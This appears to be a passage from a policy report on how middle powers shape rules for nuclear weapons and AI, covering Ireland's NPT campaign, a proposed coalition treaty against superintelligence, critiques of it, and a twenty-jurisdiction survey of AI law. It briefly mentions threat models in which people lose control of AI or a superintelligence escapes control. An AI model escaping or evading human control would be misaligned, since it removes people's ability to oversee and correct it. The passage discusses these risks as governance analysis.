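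France still intended to abstain, so the Irish arranged for the committee to approve the text by acclamation, without a vote. The General Assembly did the same on 4 December. *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, an Irish Times article by another member of the delegation, recalls the result as true unanimity, with no room for reservations. That slightly overstates the agreement, since France had a reservation and avoided recording it only because there was no vote.

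Unlike Ireland, Sweden won its vote at the same session without the countries whose cooperation it most needed. Its resolution asked on what terms countries without nuclear weapons would refuse to host an ally's. Such refusals would have threatened NATO's existing defences, and the United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution in committee. The Assembly adopted it by 58 votes to 10. The National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* credits the Irish proposal, which American diplomats had first opposed, with forming the basis of the later treaty.

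That treaty took almost seven more years, partly because the United States was slow to drop a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet. Under the NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but could not give them away. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear plants. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces this promise to the other countries' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The superpowers supported Mexico's proposals on the subject because they needed those countries to join.

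Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The NPT was not the only cause, because American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

Ireland supplied a workable text and pressed for it for four years. It gained influence and a safer world, and gave up nothing it wanted, since it had no plans to build a bomb. The superpowers gave up little more. Both were already reluctant to give nuclear weapons to other states, and the treaty was meant to prevent new nuclear rivals from emerging. Aiken believed that only the nuclear powers could build a global agreement, and that doing so was in their shared interest.

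### The 2017 treaty without the nuclear powers

By the 2010s many governments had tired of waiting for the disarmament promised under the NPT. Austria, Mexico, Ireland and several others led a campaign to ban nuclear weapons because of what they do to people. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty has been in force since January 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined since. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join.

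*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, helps to explain why the two treaties fared so differently. In its account of how norms spread, campaigners first persuade a few governments to accept a new standard of conduct. If enough governments accept it, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which others follow largely because they want to look respectable. Eventually hardly anyone questions the standard. Finnemore and Sikkink thought tipping points were rare before about a third of all states had accepted a norm. They also thought the supporters had to include the "critical" states, without which the norm could not achieve its purpose.

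More than 70 of the UN's 193 members have joined the ban treaty, which puts it past the one-third mark. But no state that owns nuclear weapons has joined, and those are the critical states for abolishing them. The critical states for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons included the two superpowers, which could supply the weapons and put pressure on allies that wanted them. Ireland spent four years winning over the superpowers before it called for treaty negotiations.

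The ban treaty's defenders answer that it was meant to work without the nuclear states' signatures, by making nuclear weapons disreputable so that investors, voters and allied governments withdraw their support. There are some signs of this, such as the decision in January 2018 by ABP, the large Dutch pension fund, to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. The defenders also point to the 1997 treaty against landmines. The United States never joined it but stopped exporting mines and for many years hardly used them.

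Judging the nuclear ban treaty by its first decade may also be unfair. In 1959 Aiken had little to show except a vote in which more countries abstained than supported him. But he could change his wording until the nuclear powers accepted it, whereas supporters of a ban treaty can't drop the ban. The landmine example has also weakened. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 five NATO members near Russia began to leave the landmine treaty. Stigma seems to restrain governments only until they feel seriously threatened, when restraint matters most.

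### The coalition proposal

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the reasoning behind the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal. It assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest, and its lead would grow until it could overpower everyone else. The paper predicts that the superpowers will race towards this point unless an international agreement stops them. It describes three ways the race could end: one superpower dominates the world permanently, a country that is falling behind attacks the leader, or people lose control of the AI and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power.

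Individual middle powers could do little about this. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold machines or chips, but according to the paper, the superpowers would probably replace those supplies within a few years. A nuclear-armed middle power such as France could threaten force, but it would struggle to specify which research would trigger an attack, and few would believe it would start a nuclear war over AI research.

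Most middle powers might therefore side with a superpower and hope to keep their sovereignty if it wins. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager". For the bet to pay off, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence, although nobody could force it to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all four is

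0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

or less than one in four.

Chatham House takes a more favourable view of siding with a superpower. It cites the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to negotiate access to advanced American models and became "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That is a fair description of alliances today, but the companion paper is about a later period, when the patron no longer needs its allies' money or energy and a good bargain made in 2026 might be worth very little. This scenario depends on AI research speeding up, and the paper concedes that the future becomes much harder to predict if progress levels off.

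The proposal's alternative is a binding treaty that middle powers can start without either superpower. It works in stages.

| Stage | What triggers it | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | A state decides to join | Nothing costly yet |
| Activation | Members have 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population | Restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them |
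| Escalation | A non-member crosses an agreed limit on dangerous research | Tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation |
| Last resort | Members consider the research as threatening as an armed attack | May claim a right of self-defence |

The treaty would set the limits and penalties in advance, and all members would act at the same time. An outsider would know what to expect and could not easily blame one country. As more states joined, a country would lose more by staying out. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join to avoid isolation, which would leave the other almost alone.

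The delay before activation is clever because no country has to displease the United States alone. But the two conditions, on output and population, are harder to meet than they look. By rough current figures, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. The EU and India together would just meet both conditions, but India would be hard to recruit, since it used its own AI summit to promote access to AI. Without India, the coalition would need several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

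#### What members would have to give up

The treaty would be combined with a system for checking that nobody was building superintelligence. One candidate is the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and have inspectors track the world's AI chips. People could keep using existing models.

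These limits are strict. OpenAI could have reached the upper limit in about 24 minutes with the computing power it had at the end of 2025. Even Switzerland's Apertus took more than six times as much computation as the draft would allow. If France and South Korea joined, they would have to stop Mistral and the South Korean national teams from training new large models. They would be giving up one of their main economic ambitions, whereas Ireland had not wanted the nuclear weapons it renounced.

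The MIRI draft also differs from the coalition proposal by putting the United States and China in charge, because Scher and colleagues think that most other states would follow those two. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

Others at the institute are more hopeful about a partial coalition. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without worldwide support if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But a coalition without the United States would lack the leading chip designer, Nvidia, and most of the large cloud companies. It would have Dutch chipmaking machines and perhaps the Taiwanese factories, though Taiwan relies on American weapons.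 Such a coalition could not stop the superpowers, but it might slow them for a few years, which would be useful if they spent the time negotiating.

### Would the members stay?

A member under pressure has a strong incentive to leave, even if it believes in the treaty. In an example with invented figures, twenty identical countries join, and each values avoiding superintelligence at €20,000 billion, roughly ten years of output for an economy like Canada's. The full coalition raises the chance of avoiding it by ten percentage points, and each member contributes half a point. The United States then tells one member to leave or face tariffs and the loss of American models, which would together cost it €150 billion.

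Benefit to that member of its own half point: 0.5% × €20,000 billion = €100 billion

Cost of staying: €150 billion

A member is €50 billion better off if it leaves. Yet if all twenty stay, each gains 10% of €20,000 billion, or €2,000 billion, far more than the punishment costs. Every member wants the coalition to hold but would prefer that others pay for it. Once one member leaves, the United States can repeat the offer to the next, and each departure weakens the coalition and makes the next one easier.

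The members could share the cost of retaliation. If the United States punished one country and all twenty split the €150 billion, each would pay €7.5 billion and staying in the treaty would be worthwhile. The treaty's joint penalties are meant to spread retaliation in this way, but the United States would choose whom to punish, and the other members would have to send that country money. If the United States punished all twenty at once, sharing would not help, though American companies would lose twenty markets.

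When an online critic raised this problem, one author agreed that it was a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, any penalty above €50 billion would be enough. But a government that is nervous about American pressure is unlikely to sign a treaty that also threatens it with heavy penalties, so the coalition might stay small.

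The author also answered that the coalition needs deep conviction. A government that expects even the best outcome of the race to end its country's independence would be hard to buy off. If the threatened member valued avoiding superintelligence at €40,000 billion, for example, its half a percentage point would be worth €200 billion and it would stay. The treaty therefore depends less on its clauses than on whether presidents and finance ministers believe the threat and keep believing it after an election. Canada gave up its digital services tax under American pressure, but it did not consider the tax necessary for its survival.

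MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* compares the situation with the Second World War, when Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union because Nazi Germany threatened them all. That alliance shows that governments can work with rivals in an emergency, but the Soviet Union joined it after Germany had invaded, and the United States entered the war after an attack on its fleet. Under the proposal, governments would accept similar sacrifices before any comparable harm had occurred.

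### Leicht's case against foreign pressure

In January 2026, Anton Leicht praised the paper as the only honest account of what it would take for other countries to stop American developers, but he thought those requirements made the plan hopeless. He called it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and said any country that deserted the coalition would gain a great deal. He also objected that overstretched governments would have to use their scarce influence on behalf of the whole world.

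His objection extends to other efforts by safety groups. They have tried European regulation, a call at the UN for "red lines", and a statement against superintelligence, and he thinks none of these can influence the United States. Such efforts worked best when AI was obscure enough for mid-level officials to settle policy quietly. Now heads of government follow it closely, and no American president wants voters to think that foreigners decide what American companies may build.

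Leicht also thinks these campaigns do harm. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European rules. Governments that might have accepted a modest treaty become suspicious when campaigners announce that its purpose is to constrain the United States. In the middle powers, safety groups lose credibility when they oppose new data centres or national models for fear of adding another competitor to the race.

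Leicht would have middle powers build resilience at home. Criminals may use AI against rich countries whose governments are poorly prepared, so those governments need better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. European countries are already rearming and could spend some of that money on defensive technology. Middle powers also need a plan for workers whose wages might in effect go to American AI companies, where the workers' own governments can't easily tax the money. Leicht argues that resilience also helps global safety, because a desperate country might otherwise start a conflict or cut off chip supplies.

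Much of this is good advice whatever one thinks of treaties. Better hospital networks and disease monitoring are useful even if superintelligence never arrives, and no foreign government can veto them. But resilience does little about the proposal's main concern, since no amount of cyber defence would protect Belgium from a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Leicht judges that middle powers can't prevent this, and so advises them to spend their effort where it has some effect.

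He also treats the two kinds of work as competing for the same people and political credit. That is partly true of campaign groups with small budgets but less true of governments, because Britain's AI Security Institute uses the same tests to supply evidence for both cyber defence and diplomacy.

#### The replies

The proposal accepts part of the criticism. It warned from the start that timing was critical, since a superpower that believed superintelligence was only a few years away might accept enormous losses to get it first. Asked about this, the same author replied that the treaty included stronger measures for that reason, and that even in bad scenarios economic pressure could gain some time. But the measures left for a late start are the most dangerous ones, because a coalition that threatened a nuclear superpower with force could cause the war it was trying to prevent.

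ControlAI has since proposed a route that avoids some of these problems. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder Miotti (2026) asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then lead an international agreement, with export controls and sanctions against anyone who refuses. He argues that inspectors could check compliance because advanced AI needs rare chips and data centres visible from space, but that this may change within a few years as chips and methods improve. A treaty led by Washington would at least avoid Leicht's complaint about foreigners governing American companies, though Miotti's article is not a reply to him.

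Miotti compares the difficulty with that of nuclear non-proliferation, which also looked unlikely at first. The comparison helps in that nobody has superintelligence yet, and Aiken argued in 1961 that it was much easier to stop weapons from spreading than to make their owners give them up. But the NPT let the leading countries keep their lead, while a ban on superintelligence would require them to stop just as they were getting close to it. To Washington and Beijing, such a ban would seem more like the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons than the NPT.

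### What the alarm of late 2026 changes

In March 2025, Leicht wrote in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that middle-power governments cared and knew less about AI than the governments they hoped to constrain. That is no longer true of Britain, whose prime minister is promoting the Manchester Compact on the advice of the country's own testers, and the Paris Call suggests that concern has spread beyond Britain.

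Concern about AI safety also seems less specifically European, now that a European minister worried about the pace of AI can quote the people who build it. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and nearly 1,400 employees of such companies signed a statement asking for the tools to make that possible.

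The American and Chinese governments, which matter most, have moved less. Leicht and Singer report that Trump showed no interest in slowing down, and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the companies' warnings as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing could change its mind once Chinese companies see serious dangers in their own models. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on nothing significant, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

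Governments have become alarmed partly because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the proposal says this is the point at which superpowers become hardest to deter. More countries might now be willing to sign, but economic pressure is less likely to work than it would have been a few years ago.

The more useful idea in Leicht's 2025 essay is that treaties usually follow a crisis. The great powers limited their navies in 1922 only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Chatham House similarly expects durable rules for AI to emerge only when doing nothing has become worse for states than cooperating. Leicht therefore wants short, narrow proposals prepared in advance, which exhausted leaders could adopt in a crisis. Ireland's campaign fits this advice. Aiken could not make the United States want his resolution, but when Kennedy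 took office, Aiken had a text that diplomats had already debated for three years.

Middle powers have done little of this preparation in their own law. Among the bans on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions, 90 concern how people use a model, 24 concern what it can do and 13 concern outcomes. Negotiators who wanted to limit the most serious dangers, such as loss of control, would find few national rules to build on. Countries could write such rules now without US approval, and a ban on abilities that no domestic model has would cost their companies very little.

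The AI agreement most like the Irish resolution would let the superpowers build whatever they wanted, but ask them to keep their most dangerous models from thieves and other states. It would ask everyone else not to acquire or publish models with the same abilities. Washington and Beijing might well find this attractive, since neither wants terrorists or new rivals to have such models. Middle powers would be safer from misuse, but they would have to restrict companies like Mistral that publish their models, and the two leaders could continue to race. In 1968 the countries without nuclear weapons asked for something in return for agreeing not to acquire them. This time, middle powers could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to the best models for civilian use and independent inspection of the companies that build them.

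## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the governments discussed so far are known for acting on AI, so they may not be typical. The broadest evidence on what middle powers do is the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya, Peru and the European Union.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The researchers worked only from official texts: laws, decrees, regulators' guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular dangers, and found 382 relevant provisions in them. These fall into four areas:

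- systemic risk assessment, or working out in advance how a model could harm a whole industry or society
- evaluation and verification, or testing a model and checking claims about it
- prohibitions, and monitoring for breaches of them
- serious incident reporting, or telling an authority after grave harm has occurred

The researchers recorded 205 "confirmed absences", cases where a full search found nothing in one of these areas and an outside expert on the country knew of nothing either. Most trackers of AI law list only the rules that exist, so a reader can't tell a country without a rule from one that nobody has checked. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, had nothing in any of the four areas.

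Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. (The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, perhaps because of borderline cases such as Germany, which reaches three only with the help of EU law.) But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have more than half of these. Brazil has 18 even though its general AI bill has not passed. They come from narrower rules on crime, courts and elections.

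The provisions are also weak in detail. Of the 136 on evaluation, six are in binding law, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to an authority. Among 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. Only three provisions on incident reporting set both a deadline and a penalty, two of them in EU law and one in a rule for Brazil's courts. If a general-purpose model caused a serious accident in Canada, none of the rules in the survey would require its developer to report it there.

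Outside the EU, the survey found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. The closest is South Korea's requirement that operators of the most powerful systems assess and manage risks. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* describes Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as ministerial help for companies that act voluntarily, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute translates the article's title as "Support for verification and certification", although one passage in the paper counts the article as a binding duty to have models evaluated.

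CERRE attributes the middle powers' preference for voluntary rules to their weak position, since the companies with the most power over AI are largely foreign. This plausibly explains why duties on developers are voluntary, but it explains less well why so many governments also let their own banks, employers and public offices assess themselves.

#### What the survey can't measure

Schwab and colleagues recorded what the texts require, not how people respond to them. In Japan they found 25 provisions and no binding law, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance would risk its licence. The 22% therefore leaves out some guidance that is compulsory in practice. It also includes South Korean duties whose fines the government has suspended.

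The four areas come largely from EU, OECD and G7 documents, which helps the EU score well. The researchers chose the countries partly for regional balance and partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages don't describe middle powers in general. They left out defence and companies' voluntary promises. They usually counted each section of a document once, so a long guidance note can outweigh a short, strict law. An AI model helped find and code about 80% of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

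#### Gaps a state can close alone

Schwab and colleagues think governments could close several gaps without waiting for an international agreement. Those with an evaluation institute could attach consequences to its findings, which would require a new mandate but no new technical skill. A government could also add what an existing law lacks. Dubai's financial free zone did this in 2026, when it created a certification system for AI restrictions it had adopted in 2023. A state too small to put pressure on a developer could send its incident records to the EU's AI Office, which can demand answers.

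All this is legally possible, but the obstacle is often political. Britain has had a skilled institute since 2023 but has not given it legal powers, mainly to protect its relations with Washington and the developers. A state acting alone can therefore most easily close the gaps that mainly affect domestic organisations, for example by requiring hospitals and banks to report serious AI failures.

### Countries with less say

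The most demanding bills outside the EU come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. All four would require developers to assess their models' risks and undergo evaluation, while richer countries such as Japan and Singapore rely on guidance. Schwab and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether countries with smaller AI industries are more ambitious regulators.

A country without an AI developer to protect has less to lose from strict duties, and France became much more hostile to such duties once it had Mistral. But bills are easy to write, and none of the four has become law. In October a Kenyan Senate committee rejected the country's bill because its penalties and paperwork could stifle local innovation, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. By December the committee advised waiting for a national policy, according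 to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

Brazil's bill has passed the Senate and is before the lower house with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Congress put off the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they didn't expect Chile's bill to go further in its present form. The pattern disappears if one counts only laws in force. The EU and South Korea are the two jurisdictions with binding, economy-wide duties on developers, and both have sizeable AI industries.

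The Kenyan committee saw a conflict between precaution and catching up, even though no Kenyan company is near the frontier. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue instead that spending on safety helps emerging economies innovate. Both could be right, because government-funded testing helps start-ups in a way that the threat of fines does not.

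Okolo and Raji (2026) argue more broadly, in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, that technical and political power reinforce each other and that poorer countries' priorities are sidelined. Their term "Global Majority" covers countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically and socially marginalised. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and few of these countries can afford to train large models. They have to use systems that foreign companies built with foreign data, which often work poorly in local conditions. The countries that host those companies also dominate rule-making.

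Those priorities do differ. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental damage, including electronic waste and the water that data centres use, as one of four main groups of risk. The strategy also covers the loss of indigenous knowledge. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, objects in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that international talks on testing assume countries already agree on what safety is.

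The evidence on who takes part in negotiations is strong. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, and none was African. India presented its 2026 summit as a correction, and 88 countries signed the declaration, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). Yet CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit* counts only 11 African countries among them, about a fifth of the continent's countries. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* judges that the summit continued the shift begun in Paris from safety towards national champions.

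Okolo and Raji want poorer countries to train more officials in AI policy, build regional centres, pay for delegates to attend negotiations and take turns leading them. In *Reframing Impact* (2026), an AI Now Institute interview, Okolo also warns against partnerships with large technology companies and recommends that these countries learn from each other. Some of this has begun. In April 2025, 49 African states endorsed a joint declaration on AI, with a proposed $60 billion fund.

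More seats would probably change what negotiators discuss but would give these countries little power over developers. The two agendas also overlap more than the dispute suggests. If a model's safeguard fails in Swahili, for example, that is a problem for Kenyan users and for anyone a Swahili speaker could harm with the model's help.

### The cases side by side

The table sets the historical cases beside the AI ones. Its money column mixes yearly budgets, promises and plans, so it gives only a sense of scale.

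| Case | Main means | Public money | Binding force | Catching up | Governance leadership | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, embryo research | Time limit and licences | Cost of a regulator | Criminal law | Protected an existing lead | Many countries adopted the limit | A firm limit, which blocked little research until 2016 |
| Ireland, nuclear weapons | UN resolutions | Diplomats' time | None at first, then a treaty | Not an aim | Its text became the basis of the treaty | Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared |
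| Luxembourg, space mining | Property rights and subsidies | €200 million committed | Law, mostly permissive | Attracted start-ups; an early one failed | Similar laws elsewhere, credit shared with the United States | Not a main aim |
| Malta, cryptocurrency | Licences | Cost of a regulator | Law | Little until EU licences arrived | Unclear | Gaps in its checks on applicants |
| European Union | AI Act and Code of Practice | 36 evaluation staff; about €10 billion for computing | Law, with large fines | Still far behind | Most leading developers signed the Code; few states copied the Act | Duties on developers in force, others postponed |
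| Britain, AI | Testing institute | About £66 million a year | Voluntary | Not through testing | Several countries copied the institute | Developers repaired safeguards |
| France | Mistral, data centres and summits | Up to €10 billion from the state bank | EU law only | One strong company, well behind the leaders | Many signatures on vague texts | Little of its own |
| South Korea | General law and model programmes | 4.7 trillion won for the frontier programme | Law, with fines mostly suspended | Too early to tell | Summit host with an early law | Little so far |
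| Canada | Computing, Cohere and partnerships | C$2.4 billion in the 2024 budget | No general AI law | One established company, not at the frontier | Partnership with Germany | Mostly voluntary |
| Singapore | Guidance, free tests and scientific meetings | S$70 million for language models | Mostly voluntary | Useful regional models | Shaped a guide for ten countries | Depends on companies |
| Switzerland | Open model and a summit | 20 million francs for research, 6 million for the summit | No AI act yet | About two years behind at release | Unclear until the 2027 summit | New duties years away |

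The largest sums went into catching up, but none has brought a state to the frontier. Influence over the rules often cost much less, and it didn't depend on legal force. Singapore's voluntary framework shaped a guide for a whole region, while South Korea's binding law has had no comparable effect abroad. Precaution depended more on legal force, because voluntary arrangements reduced some risks but only where developers were willing to cooperate.

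### Four explanations of influence

#### Prior technical strength

British embryo research fits this explanation best. British scientists had led the field for two decades before the 1990 Act, and other countries took the resulting limit seriously. The Irish case fits worst, because Ireland changed the rules for nuclear weapons without having any or knowing how to build them.

Canada's scientists have worldwide influence, but its government has had little success in getting others to adopt Canadian rules. Technical strength and influence over rules evidently don't always go together.

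#### Market size

The EU is the clearest example of a large market giving its rules influence. Most leading developers signed its Code of Practice, and Anthropic applied a watermark worldwide because of the AI Act. Singapore's influence is the hardest to explain this way, since its market of six million people can't account for the region's interest in its framework.

The size of the EU market puts pressure on companies, which lose sales if they refuse to comply, but a government loses no sales by declining to copy a European law. Kenya's bill still borrowed partly from the AI Act, including its four levels of risk, according to Capital FM Kenya's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026). The simplest explanation is that the EU had a complete text ready. The Kenyan committee's objections suggest that a law written for a rich market of 450 million people may not suit a country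 with far fewer lawyers and inspectors. Okolo and Raji make much the same criticism of the Brussels effect.

#### A skill developers need

Britain's AI Security Institute fits this pattern well. Developers repaired safeguards after its experts found ways around them, and Burnham relied on its warnings when he took up AI diplomacy. South Korea fits the pattern least. Its companies make memory chips that the whole industry needs, but the country lost access to Anthropic's new models in June 2026 along with everyone else.

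The difference may be how easily a government can use the skill. British officials can offer a developer a test without hurting British industry, whereas South Korea would have to hold back valuable exports. Even the British institute lost early access to a new model for five weeks when the White House intervened.

#### The leading state's consent

Ireland fits this explanation best. Aiken made no progress while the Americans worried about the effect on NATO, but succeeded after Ireland changed the text to suit both superpowers. The nuclear-armed states did not consent to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none has disarmed because of it.

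The EU fits the pattern least well, because its duties for general-purpose models took effect on time despite American objections. That could change if the duties became costly for developers.

#### Comparing the four

None of these explanations covers every case, partly because states were trying to influence different people. A large market gives a state influence over companies, while skill in testing gives it influence over both companies and ministers who need advice. The leading state's consent matters most when a rule would limit what that state or its companies may build, and much less when a rule covers how a local bank uses AI. In the AI cases, American consent seems most useful for explaining what governments have not done, since Britain and Canada have both hesitated over AI laws with Washington in mind.

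The successful cases also suggest a fifth explanation, that a simple text was ready at the right time. Anyone could count fourteen days, and diplomats had been debating Aiken's proposal for more than two years by the time Kennedy took office. But many failed campaigns must have had a simple text too.

### How far to trust the comparison

If each of the four explanations either applies to a case or doesn't, there are

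2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

possible combinations, and the table has only eleven cases. Even if every case were clear, it would be impossible to separate the effects reliably. The cases also overlap. France, Luxembourg and Malta belong to the EU, and Ireland joined its predecessor in 1973. Britain's safety summit led to the ones in South Korea and France, so these aren't independent experiments.

Most of the AI policies are also hard to judge because they are less than four years old, whereas the embryo law is 36 and the nuclear treaty 58. Malta's crypto policy looked like a failure in 2020 and like foresight in January 2025, but six months later European supervisors were criticising it. Opinions of South Korea's law or the Manchester Compact could change just as quickly.

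People also remember successes better than failures. Suppose a hundred small states try to shape the rules for a new technology and ten succeed. If historians write about nine of the successes and only nine of the ninety failures, half of their cases will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten. The American report that proposed a 14-day limit in 1979 is much less famous than Warnock's, and few people now cite Sweden's 1961 resolution on nuclear weapons. Including Luxembourg and Malta corrects this bias a little. Schwab and colleagues help more by confirming where rules are missing, but their findings don't show which states tried to gain influence and failed.

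These problems affect some conclusions less than others. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something is always necessary. Ireland shows that a state doesn't need to own a technology to shape the rules for it, and Singapore shows that it doesn't need a large market. Neither case shows how often other small states could do the same.
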